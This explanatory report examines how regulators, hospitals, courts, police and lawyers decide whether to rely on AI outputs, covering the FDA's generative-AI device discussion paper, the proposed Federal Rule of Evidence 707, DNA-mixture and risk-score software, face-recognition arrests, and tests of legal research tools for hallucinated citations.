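### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, is difficult to test by the usual methods. A program that detects brain bleeds takes one kind of input and gives one of two answers, whereas a medical chatbot can receive any question and may answer the same one differently each time. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA as acknowledging that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for traditional testing to be practical.

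The FDA set out some alternatives on 18 August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is not draft or final guidance, and it proposes no change of policy. The FDA leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what it discusses. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), formal policy may be months or years away.

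Sources disagree on whether the FDA has authorised any generative AI devices. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it had authorised none. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, counts UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics also describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, which may explain the disagreement.

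The FDA's first idea is to place each function on two axes. One measures how independently the function acts, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four positions:

| Position | What the function does |
|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Gives information, such as a risk score for a future heart attack |
| Informational, action-directing | Urges an action, such as going to an emergency department |
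| Action-taking, supervised | Acts under a health professional's supervision, for example by starting a set of clinical orders |
| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Acts without supervision |

The other axis measures how serious the harm could be if someone relies on a wrong output. This can differ even when the software acts equally independently. For example, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Innolitics gives examples from the lower end of the activity axis, in which the software only provides information. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, but advising a patient on how to adjust her insulin carries a lot.

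The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can direct action without words like "recommend" or "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A conversation can also start with general information and drift into instructions. For tools that tell people when to seek care, the FDA counts advising too much care as an error, as well as advising too little. Sending everyone to hospital wastes resources and causes anxiety, and in time people may stop trusting the advice.

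The FDA is considering placing measurements and laboratory tests higher on the consequences axis, because users often cannot verify the basis for them. It may also place functions for patients higher, since a patient may not recognise a wrong answer. In effect, the FDA would want more evidence about a system when users are less able to check its output at the point of use.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but objects to treating all tools for patients as riskier. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers, says the FDA should consider how an output leads to action. Information for a patient to discuss at her next appointment is less dangerous than an instruction to change her medication now. That seems right if she waits for the appointment before acting.

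The Chamber also wants objective criteria and worked examples, because without them two companies could place similar devices differently. It fears that sharp lines between categories would lead makers to design devices with the lines in mind rather than the risk. The FDA has not said how much evidence it would require at each position, so it is too early to tell how sharp the lines would be.

### Examining software like a doctor

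The FDA's second idea is to assess generative devices in a similar way to medical students, with benchmarking followed by clinical confirmation. Medical schools do not test students on every case they might meet. Students pass examinations, practise under supervision and face further assessment later.

Benchmarking would test the device outside the clinic. Innolitics lists ten elements that the FDA would choose from, depending on the device's use and risk. Some concern safety, such as whether the device escalates in time when a patient gets worse during a conversation, or expresses false confidence when the evidence is contested. Others concern clinical skill, such as adjusting a dose for weight and kidney function. Testers would also repeat and reword questions, change the order of the inputs, and compare results for people with different dialects and levels of literacy.

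They would examine the finished product as patients or doctors will use it, not just the underlying language model. The maker would set the methods and pass marks in advance, and the graders would have to be independent of both the maker and the model's developer. A language model could be a grader if it met the same standard.

Clinical confirmation would then test the device under real or realistic conditions. The FDA describes five approaches, in order of increasing rigour:

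- running the device on data from past patients;
- shadow deployment, in which the device handles real cases but nobody uses its outputs for care;
- conversations with actors trained to play patients;
- having clinicians judge the device's outputs in real cases;
- a prospective study, which follows new patients and may be a randomised trial.

The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device.

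A licence is also a record-based ground for reliance. It justifies reliance partly because someone who passes the examinations probably has abilities that carry over to cases the examiners left out. Queloz and Beckmann doubt whether a language model's success carries over in this way. Their doubts apply more to benchmarking than to clinical confirmation, because clinical confirmation could use cases from the setting where doctors will use the device.

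The Chamber similarly objects to claims about general "competency". It wants tests of specific tasks, with a statement of where the system is unreliable. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, rejects the literal version of the analogy, in which AI would be licensed as a physician. Its answer in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* is "Not AI". The practical difference may be smaller than the language suggests. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do.

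The choice of pass mark may matter more. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* quotes two options, comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". By definition, about half of clinicians are at least as good as the median. A device that only just met that standard could help the weaker half, but the rest would have no reason to defer to it, just as the Danish trainee had no reason to defer to RAPID ICH.

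### Less evidence before sale, more after it

The FDA is also considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device in return for more monitoring after sale. The maker could periodically repeat the benchmark tests, have independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and check for drift, meaning changes in the system, its inputs or its users that make earlier error rates outdated.

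Innolitics strongly favours this trade because a premarket study tests one version of a product on one population, months before launch, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Although the company has a commercial interest in cheaper authorisation, its argument is sound but limited.

However, monitoring finds faults in a device that is already affecting patients, and it can be slow. Suppose independent doctors review 200 brain scans a month and 15 show a bleed, which is the Danish base rate. A tool that detects 95% of bleeds will miss at most one of the 15 in about 83% of months. A tool that detects only 90%, and so misses twice as many bleeds on average, will do equally well in about 55% of months. One good month is therefore weak evidence that the tool has not got worse.

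Accepting more uncertainty before sale is easier to defend for a device whose errors are mild or easy to notice. If a tool might overlook a stroke, the first patients bear that risk while evidence accumulates. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after sale to settle some questions about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. She also thinks the proposed monitoring may require new legal powers.

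Many device makers also build on a language model owned by another company, which can change the model without involving them. The FDA suggests a confidential "master file" in which the model's developer could describe its training data, known failures and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications with the developer's permission. Filing would be voluntary, and each maker would still have to prove that its own device is safe and effective.

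### Who should answer for errors?

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. The AMA called for risk-based oversight. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that other provider groups want makers to answer for the safety and performance of their devices, on the grounds that makers are best placed to evaluate them.

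The AMA went further in November 2026, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). It called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA thinks that organisation should be responsible for harmful errors. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in an earlier version of the framework, the AMA also objected to vendors' indemnification clauses, which make one party cover another's losses.

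The AMA's argument is strongest when a plausible recommendation is based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis and the doctor cannot verify the inputs. It would be unfair to blame her for omitting a check she could not make. The argument is much weaker if the data were on the screen and she didn't look. The intended use of exempt decision-support software includes the doctor's own review, so a doctor who accepts every recommendation without reading it is arguably not using the software as intended.

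Contracts can make a doctor responsible for checking a program's output even if she has neither the time nor the information to do so. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a program that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, because many systems are opaque, which makes flaws hard to identify. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approaches for generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but that in her experience "that's not always happening".

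### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires both kinds of ground for systems it classes as high-risk. In medicine, these include AI in devices that already need outside assessment under EU law, and systems that triage emergency patients. In justice, they include systems that help judges interpret facts and law, help police assess the reliability of evidence, estimate the risk that someone will offend, or identify people remotely from their faces.

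Providers of these systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions for use. This is a record-based ground, and the Act sets no numerical threshold. Providers must also design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the result. The organisation using the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. (The system must also keep logs of its operation.)

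The Act is stricter about remote identification by face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can exempt the police from this requirement where it would be disproportionate. A rule like this might have helped Robert Dillon, but only if the two people had checked evidence other than the photographs instead of just comparing them again.

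Before sale, the provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. For medical devices, an outside body checks this as part of its existing review. Providers of most systems for police and courts assess their own systems. A program that estimates the risk of reoffending can therefore face less outside scrutiny than one that looks for brain bleeds, even though the person it scores is no more able than a patient to test the result.

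The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for listed uses, such as those in justice, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The United Kingdom has no equivalent act. Its Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI with a medical purpose under the same rules as other devices. Makers of the lowest-risk devices declare their own compliance, and other makers need an outside assessment. Since June 2025, companies selling devices in Great Britain have had stronger duties to monitor them and report serious incidents. The MHRA also runs AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with companies on the problems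 of testing new AI products. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. Like the FDA, the MHRA relies mainly on evidence about the system, and it is putting more weight on evidence collected after a product is sold.

### What hospitals have to find out for themselves

None of these regulators measures a tool's error rate on a particular hospital's patients. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, issued voluntary guidance that gives much of this work to the hospital. Under the guidance, a hospital should ask the vendor before using a tool how it was tested and whether the test population resembled the hospital's own patients. The hospital should then validate the tool locally. After deployment, it should monitor the tool's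 quality, more closely if the tool directly influences clinical decisions, and report safety problems confidentially so that other hospitals can learn from them.

Local validation tests a tool on the hospital's own patients instead of relying on results from elsewhere, but it can take a lot of work. The 844 scans in the Danish study were enough to measure specificity well, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 77%. But only 63 of them showed bleeds, so the interval for sensitivity is wider, from about 77% to 93%. A hospital that did the same would soon learn whether a tool raises too many false alarms, but would need far longer to learn how many bleeds it misses. A small hospital may not have enough scans or specialists to do this.

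Hospitals cannot leave it entirely to vendors to monitor an AI tool's error rate, though many would like to. The error rate can change when the vendor updates the software, or when the hospital buys a new scanner or begins to see older patients, so each needs information that the other holds.

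## On what grounds do courts, police and lawyers accept AI?

A hospital can spend months measuring a tool's errors before anyone relies on it, but a court has to decide whether to accept one output in one case. The court often knows little about the software, and the two sides usually disagree about the output. US federal courts have a test for such evidence that is older than modern AI. The test comes from the law on expert witnesses and covers both the method and its use in the particular case.

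### The test for expert evidence

Ordinary witnesses mostly testify about what they saw or heard, while experts may give opinions. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls an expert must show that four things are more likely than not true:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury, or the judge in a trial without one;
- the testimony rests on enough facts or data;
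- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case.

The test comes largely from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Before that case, many courts admitted scientific evidence if experts in the field generally accepted the method, and some states still do. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court told federal trial judges to assess reliability themselves. It suggested asking whether anyone had tested the method, whether other scientists had reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, what standards govern its use, and whether experts accept it.

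Those questions are about a method's record, and *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) shows that good answers to them may not be enough. A tyre had burst, killing a passenger, and an expert who looked at the tyre and felt it concluded that it was defective. The Court asked whether the expert could use this method to reach a conclusion about this particular tyre, which was bald in places and had badly repaired punctures, not whether inspecting tyres is a sensible method in general. It upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony.

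In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology made a similar distinction in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. The council said a method has foundational validity if studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with measured error rates low enough for its intended use. It has validity as applied if the examiner can use the method reliably and did so in the case. The council tied foundational validity to Rule 702's requirement that methods be reliable, and validity as applied to the requirement that they be applied reliably.

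Fingerprint comparison passed the council's test for foundational validity, although its false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another. An examiner could still misapply the method, for example by changing which features she marks on the crime-scene print after seeing the suspect's print.

Validity as applied is only partly a point-of-use check. It also depends on the examiner's record in proficiency tests and on whether the samples in the validation studies resembled the sample in the case, which is the reference class problem again. The evidence about the particular output is mainly the account of what the examiner did, and that can show only that she followed the method. An examiner who follows it perfectly will still report some false matches, and identifying them takes other evidence.

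### AI evidence without an expert

When an expert relies on an AI output, the judge can question the expert about the AI. This check is missing when nobody with expertise testifies. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, gives an example in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). A witness presents a face recognition result after having only "pressed the button", without understanding the software. Rule 702, which governs expert testimony, does not clearly apply to this witness, who offers no opinion of their own. Another rule lets a party certify that a printout came from a certain program, but the printout can still be wrong.

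In the spring of 2025 the committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close the gap. It was worried about AI processes that are "difficult (if not impossible) to audit and certify" (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025). The proposal covered "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert but that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. Such evidence would have to meet Rule 702's four conditions. The judiciary published the text for comment in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments, as well as testimony at two hearings (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

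Some commenters saw no problem yet and wanted to wait. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) supports the rule's goals but argues that its text would probably backfire by encouraging unreliable evidence. By setting conditions for AI evidence without an expert, the rule also shows lawyers that they can try to do without one.

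In hearing testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one witness wanted standards written for machines, so that judges would not have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses". But the same output would then face one set of standards with an expert and another without, and a party could choose whichever was easier.

The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. The new version refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines, requires a party to give the other side reasonable notice, and makes an expert the normal requirement. A draft note lists what judges would usually consider:

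- whether the inputs are good enough, including whether the training data represent the population involved in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case;
- which records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether organisations independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opposing party can get access to it, for example through research licences;
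- whether the opposing party has learned enough about how and why the system works, including the kind of information a human expert would have to disclose.

This list suits AI better than *Daubert*'s, because a published error rate is of little use to a defendant who cannot find out whether it applies to him. Of the items on the list, reproducing the output comes closest to checking the particular result, but it is a weak check because a program can reproduce the same mistake every time.

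The committee chose not to publish the redraft for comment until technology experts had examined it at its autumn meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the autumn symposium was to consider whether the rule is necessary at all. (LCJ is Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporate defendants' interests.)

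The committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings and images. Deepfakes raise a question about authenticity, and the committee has a separate draft rule for them. New AI rules look unlikely. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

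In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes another way to close the gap. He points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit. If a neighbour had named the defendant, the officer generally could not repeat it, because that would be hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and let the existing exceptions determine which ones a jury may hear.

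Furman's report considers the hearsay rule poorly suited to AI because its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. That is a good objection to the remedy, but a weaker one to using the rule to screen evidence. Rule 807, an existing exception to the hearsay rule, directs the judge to consider whether other evidence corroborates the particular statement. Rule 702 has no such requirement, yet whether other evidence corroborates a face match may be the most useful question a judge could ask about it.

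### Can validation studies replace an expert?

The sharpest disagreement over Rule 707 was about whether a party should ever be able to use AI evidence without an expert to support it. Some commenters said never, while others thought that unbiased validation tests could be enough, or that AI might one day be "self-validating".

As a compromise, the redraft would ordinarily require a party to have an expert explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but would let a court accept other proof in "exceptional circumstances". The draft note gives the example of convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

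The note is stricter about systems that nobody can explain. A court should usually find their reliability unproven, but the party offering the evidence can overcome this by showing how developers trained the system and that it rarely errs. The version in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) let the party do this with validation studies and without an expert, but the May 2026 text adds the words "through an expert".

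The requirement to explain how the system works fits Holm's Explanation View of medical AI, and the exception for a low error rate fits Holm's Validation View. On the arguments so far, validating a system should be able to replace explaining how it works, but it cannot so easily replace a person who knows the validation study. Someone has to tell the court if, for example, the test photographs were sharper than the footage in the case or the developer chose them, and the other side has to be able to question that person.

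So the presumption in favour of an expert seems right, though the most useful expert may be one who understands testing rather than one who can explain the algorithm. But the rule would apply to both sides, and a defendant who wants to use an AI output to show his innocence may not be able to afford an expert.

### A face match under the redraft

Prosecutors dropped the charges against Robert Dillon, so no jury heard about the face match. If they had gone to trial and offered the match through the officer who ran the search, they would have had to establish four things under the redraft.

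**Help for the jury.** Jurors can compare two photographs themselves, so a software match helps them only if it adds to what they can see. Suppose the software, at a given setting, wrongly matches one in a million pairs of strangers. A search of 38 million photographs would then return about 38 wrong people. Even if the software also finds the culprit, each of the 39 matches has about a 1 in 39 chance of being right, before anyone considers other evidence. A jury that heard only "the computer matched him" would probably assume much better odds.

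**Sufficient facts or data.** The image came from grainy surveillance footage. Prosecutors would have to show that it contained enough detail for the software and say whether anyone had edited it before the search. Under the draft note, the judge would also consider whether the training data represented people like those in the case.

**Reliable principles and methods.** The system would need to have been tested on surveillance images similar in quality to those in the case, not only on passport-style photographs. The test database would also need to be similar in size, because the number of false matches grows with the number of people searched.

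**Reliable application to the case.** The court would need to know who picked the frame, which settings the officer used, where Dillon ranked on the list, and why somebody chose him from it. It would also need records detailed enough to repeat the search with the same software version and photographs.

An officer who only pressed the button could answer few of these questions. The prosecution would need an expert, and without one the judge would probably have to exclude the match.

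Yet a match could meet all four requirements even if strong evidence contradicted it, such as the licence-plate search that found no sign of Dillon's vehicles or the 300 miles between his home and the restaurant. At a trial this is reasonable, because the judge decides whether the method is fit for the jury to hear about, and the jury weighs the match against all the other evidence. But this doesn't help someone like Dillon, who was in a cell long before any trial.

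### DNA-mixture software

Courts have had longest to work out their approach with software that interprets DNA mixtures. A swab from a gun may carry DNA from several people, in amounts so small that parts of each profile are missing. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele model how such a mixture could have arisen and calculate a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same data if an unknown person contributed instead

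The odds that the suspect contributed to the DNA sample are the likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds based on the other evidence, so a ratio of one million does not mean that those odds are a million to one. The calculation also doesn't show when or how the DNA got there.

An analyst usually presents the result, so Rule 702 applies. The 2016 council considered this software promising but thought the evidence supported it only within limits. For mixtures of three people, the person of interest had to have contributed at least 20% of the DNA. In *United States v. Gissantaner*, the laboratory put the defendant's share of DNA on a pistol at 7%, and STRmix gave a ratio of 49 million. The trial judge excluded the result, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in 2021, finding the software and the laboratory's use of it reliable enough for a jury.

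Laboratories can validate the software on mixtures they have made themselves, but it is hard to test such a result in a particular case, because nobody knows who touched the gun. One option is to run a second program. In 2023 William Thompson, who studies forensic evidence, described a federal case with results from both STRmix and TrueAllele. In both, the data were more probable if the suspect had *not* contributed to the sample than if the suspect had, but the size of the difference varied greatly. They were 24 times as probable according to STRmix, and between 1.2 million and 16.7 million times as probable according to TrueAllele.

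If the other evidence had made the odds 1,000 to 1 that he contributed to the sample, STRmix's figure would have lowered them to about 42 to 1, which still points strongly to him. TrueAllele's lowest figure would have turned them into 1,200 to 1 against. So either at least one program was badly wrong about the strength of the evidence or the sample was too poor to interpret, but the comparison doesn't show which program to believe. It is still useful because a jury that heard only one of the figures would have had no reason to doubt it.

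Defendants have often asked for the source code (the instructions that programmers wrote), and developers have often refused, claiming it is a trade secret. A California appeals court sided with TrueAllele's developer in *People v. Chubbs* (2015). In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court ordered access for the defence under a protective order, although the developer had argued that reading TrueAllele's 170,000 lines of code would take about eight and a half years.

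That argument is true of reading every line, but an expert can go straight to the parts that matter. When a federal judge gave a defence expert access to FST, a program that New York City's laboratory had built, the expert found a function that dropped some data from certain calculations. The laboratory had not described the function in its published validation, but maintained that it did not undermine the results.

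Developers have a stronger argument when they say that testing, unlike reading code, reveals error rates. Code can still reveal a fault that the tests missed, which is most likely to matter when the case lies outside the tested range, as Gissantaner's arguably did. Defendants would probably gain more from running the program on samples they choose than from reading the code. The redraft of Rule 707 moves toward this by including a factor on research licences.

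### Risk scores at sentencing

The federal rules of evidence, except those on privilege, do not apply when a judge issues a warrant, decides on bail or passes sentence, and many states have similar exceptions. About nine in ten federal defendants also plead guilty. An AI output can therefore greatly affect a criminal case without meeting Rule 702.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) is the leading case on AI at sentencing. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. A report to the judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending from a person's criminal history and answers to a questionnaire. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

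Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the company kept secret how COMPAS weighs its factors. Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected the appeal, noting that he could check whether his answers and record were correct and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and required them to explain what other factors support the sentence. Reports must also carry warnings, including that the method is secret, that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about whether it rates minority offenders' risk too high.

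The warning about local validation is remarkable. It tells the judge that a basic record-based ground is missing and then leaves her free to consider the score anyway. A judge who reads it knows that she should give the score less weight but has no way to tell how much less. (Even local data on release decisions have gaps, since nobody sees how a jailed person would have behaved if free.)

The limits on use are also difficult to apply. The court allowed judges to consider the scores when deciding whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision. For many offenders the alternative is prison, so this is close to deciding whether to imprison them, which the court said scores must not determine. And a judge who has seen a "high risk" score cannot easily know what sentence she would have given without it.

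Loomis's opportunity to correct his answers was a point-of-use check, but only of the inputs. Even if every answer is right, the score still describes how often people with similar answers reoffended. The court recognised that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals. It therefore insisted that no decision rest on the score alone, which is also the usual rule for face matches.

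### Face matches as leads

Many police departments classify a face match as an investigative lead, which an officer may follow up but which is not grounds for an arrest. This is sound, because a lead of a kind that is wrong 38 times out of 39 can still be worth an hour of a detective's time if the crime is serious and the follow-up is discreet.

The *Washington Post* reported in January 2025 that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a facial recognition match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. Jacksonville Beach's policy on leads did not prevent Dillon's arrest.

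Detroit's rules are more specific. They come from a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested over stolen watches. Officers may not arrest someone based on a face match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. The second ban matters because, as the ACLU of Florida argued about Dillon's case, such a line-up may only repeat the match. Detroit in effect defines which point-of-use checks count, while most policies only call for "corroboration" or further investigation, which an officer can satisfy by looking at the same face again. The two-person check in the EU AI Act has the same weakness.

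Calling a match a lead is supposed to make up for its weakness as evidence, but it can also keep anyone from finding out how weak the match was. If prosecutors never offer it at trial, no judge examines the software under Rule 702, and the defence may not even learn that police used it. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence information about a face search, including the software's error rates. Without that information, the defence could not argue that police had started with the wrong man.

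### The English presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. This is a weaker ground than one based on a record, because the party relying on the computer does not have to produce any record.

The law used to be stricter. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party had to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, found this burdensome and recommended repeal in 1997. It accepted the view that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or come from mistakes in the data people enter. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, leaving the common-law presumption.

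The Post Office's Horizon system shows what can go wrong when courts rely on computer evidence. Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied to thousands of local branches, was ordinary accounting software, not AI. When it showed that money was missing, the Post Office blamed the sub-postmasters who ran the branches. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, mostly in cases the Post Office brought itself. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

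The Post Office's own conduct was also a cause. The Court of Appeal found that it had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly and to disclose problems it knew about. The presumption made these failures more damaging, because a sub-postmaster had to point to evidence of a fault before anyone had to prove that the system worked, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs that might have contained such evidence. The errors were also not detectable in the way the Law Commission had assumed, since a false shortfall on the screen looked exactly like a real one.

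In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to reform the presumption, which was still law when the call for evidence closed in April. A major difficulty is deciding which evidence the reform should cover. If prosecutors had to prove the reliability of every phone and email server, trials would slow down for little benefit, so the ministry suggested focusing on evidence generated by software and excluding material such as text messages and photographs.

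Paul Marshall, a barrister, and several colleagues had already proposed a workable approach, in which the party relying on a computer would first disclose the computer's known faults, its error logs and how its operators manage changes. That party would have to prove the computer reliable only if the disclosure was inadequate or revealed a problem. This would give the other side the means to raise a doubt, which the sub-postmasters lacked. It would also help with AI, though an AI system can be wrong without any fault appearing in a log.

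### The duty to verify

Lawyers and judges also use AI for their own work, mainly to search, summarise and draft, and the professional rules for this rely mainly on checking the output. After filings cited invented judgments, the English High Court held in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025) that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them. In the US, a lawyer who signs a court filing vouches that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its contents, whatever software she used. The federal courts in eastern Virginia have no standing orders on AI, according to the law firm Baker Botts, but the firm advises lawyers to verify citations and expect sanctions for invented ones.

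The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) is more flexible, because the amount of checking it requires depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts may not need to read every contract if she has already compared the tool's summaries of a smaller sample with the documents and found them accurate. As in a hospital's local validation, the lawyer's own test results replace part of the check on each output.

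Checking only a sample is sensible for summaries, because reading every contract would defeat the purpose of the tool. It is a poor way to check citations, since looking up a case takes minutes and a single invented one can mislead a court. The sample also has to be large enough. If a lawyer checks 30 summaries and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be close to 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

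The judiciary's guidance in England and Wales holds judges personally responsible for anything produced in their name. It advises against using AI chatbots for legal analysis or for research they cannot verify independently. Interim guidance for US federal courts, issued in July 2025, tells judges and staff to review and independently verify AI output, and warns against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases.

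A judge can verify that a precedent cited by an AI exists and contains the quoted passage. It is less clear how she would verify an AI's suggestion that one witness is more believable than another, because there is nothing to look up. She would have to weigh the testimony herself, and then she would no longer need the suggestion.

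## What do reputation and benchmark scores show about real use?

Lawyers would spend much less time verifying citations if they could trust a research tool never to invent one. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the United States, began selling AI tools in late 2023. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that the company's method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Neither company published evidence for its claims, according to *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024). Lawyers who believed the claims were therefore relying on little more than the companies' reputations.

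### When a good name is evidence

A maker's reputation is evidence that its tool is reliable if the maker loses by being wrong and its errors come to light. When a legal research tool invents a case, the opposing lawyer looks it up and finds nothing, the judge may impose sanctions, and the maker gets bad publicity. When the tool cites a real case that doesn't support the claim, the error is more likely to escape notice. A legal publisher's reputation is therefore better evidence that the cases its tool cites exist than that the tool describes them correctly.

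Either condition can fail. A company that sells face recognition software may never hear about the innocent people its software lists as possible matches. A developer whose licence agreement shields it from liability, as in the Alabama heart-screening case, can still lose customers, but only if hospitals find out about the errors.

An endorsement is about as informative as the measurements behind it. Magesh and colleagues cite a count showing that at least 41 of the 100 largest US law firms had begun using some form of AI by January 2024. At that time, nobody had published a systematic test of the leading AI tools for legal research. Another firm could reasonably infer from the count that its competitors found AI useful, but not how often the tools were wrong.

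Official clearance is better evidence than a brand's reputation because a regulator has looked at some data, but it covers only one version of a product and one intended use. The most useful parts of a clearance are the stated error rates and the patients they came from, which a hospital ignores if it treats clearance as a general sign of quality.

### Testing the "hallucination-free" tools

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested three of these legal products in spring 2024. Each product searches its company's database and passes the documents it finds to a language model, which writes an answer from them. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, helps because the model has the relevant text to work from. But the search can return a case from the wrong state or one that a later court overruled, and the model can misread the right case.

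The team asked each product 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, 70 were about law that varies by place or had recently changed, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. The team registered the questions before running them, so it could not pick the ones that made the tools fail. Legally trained raters scored every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source.

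| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4, which had no database to search. Ask Practical Law AI matches Lexis+ AI in the last column mainly because it gave so few complete answers. Nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's.

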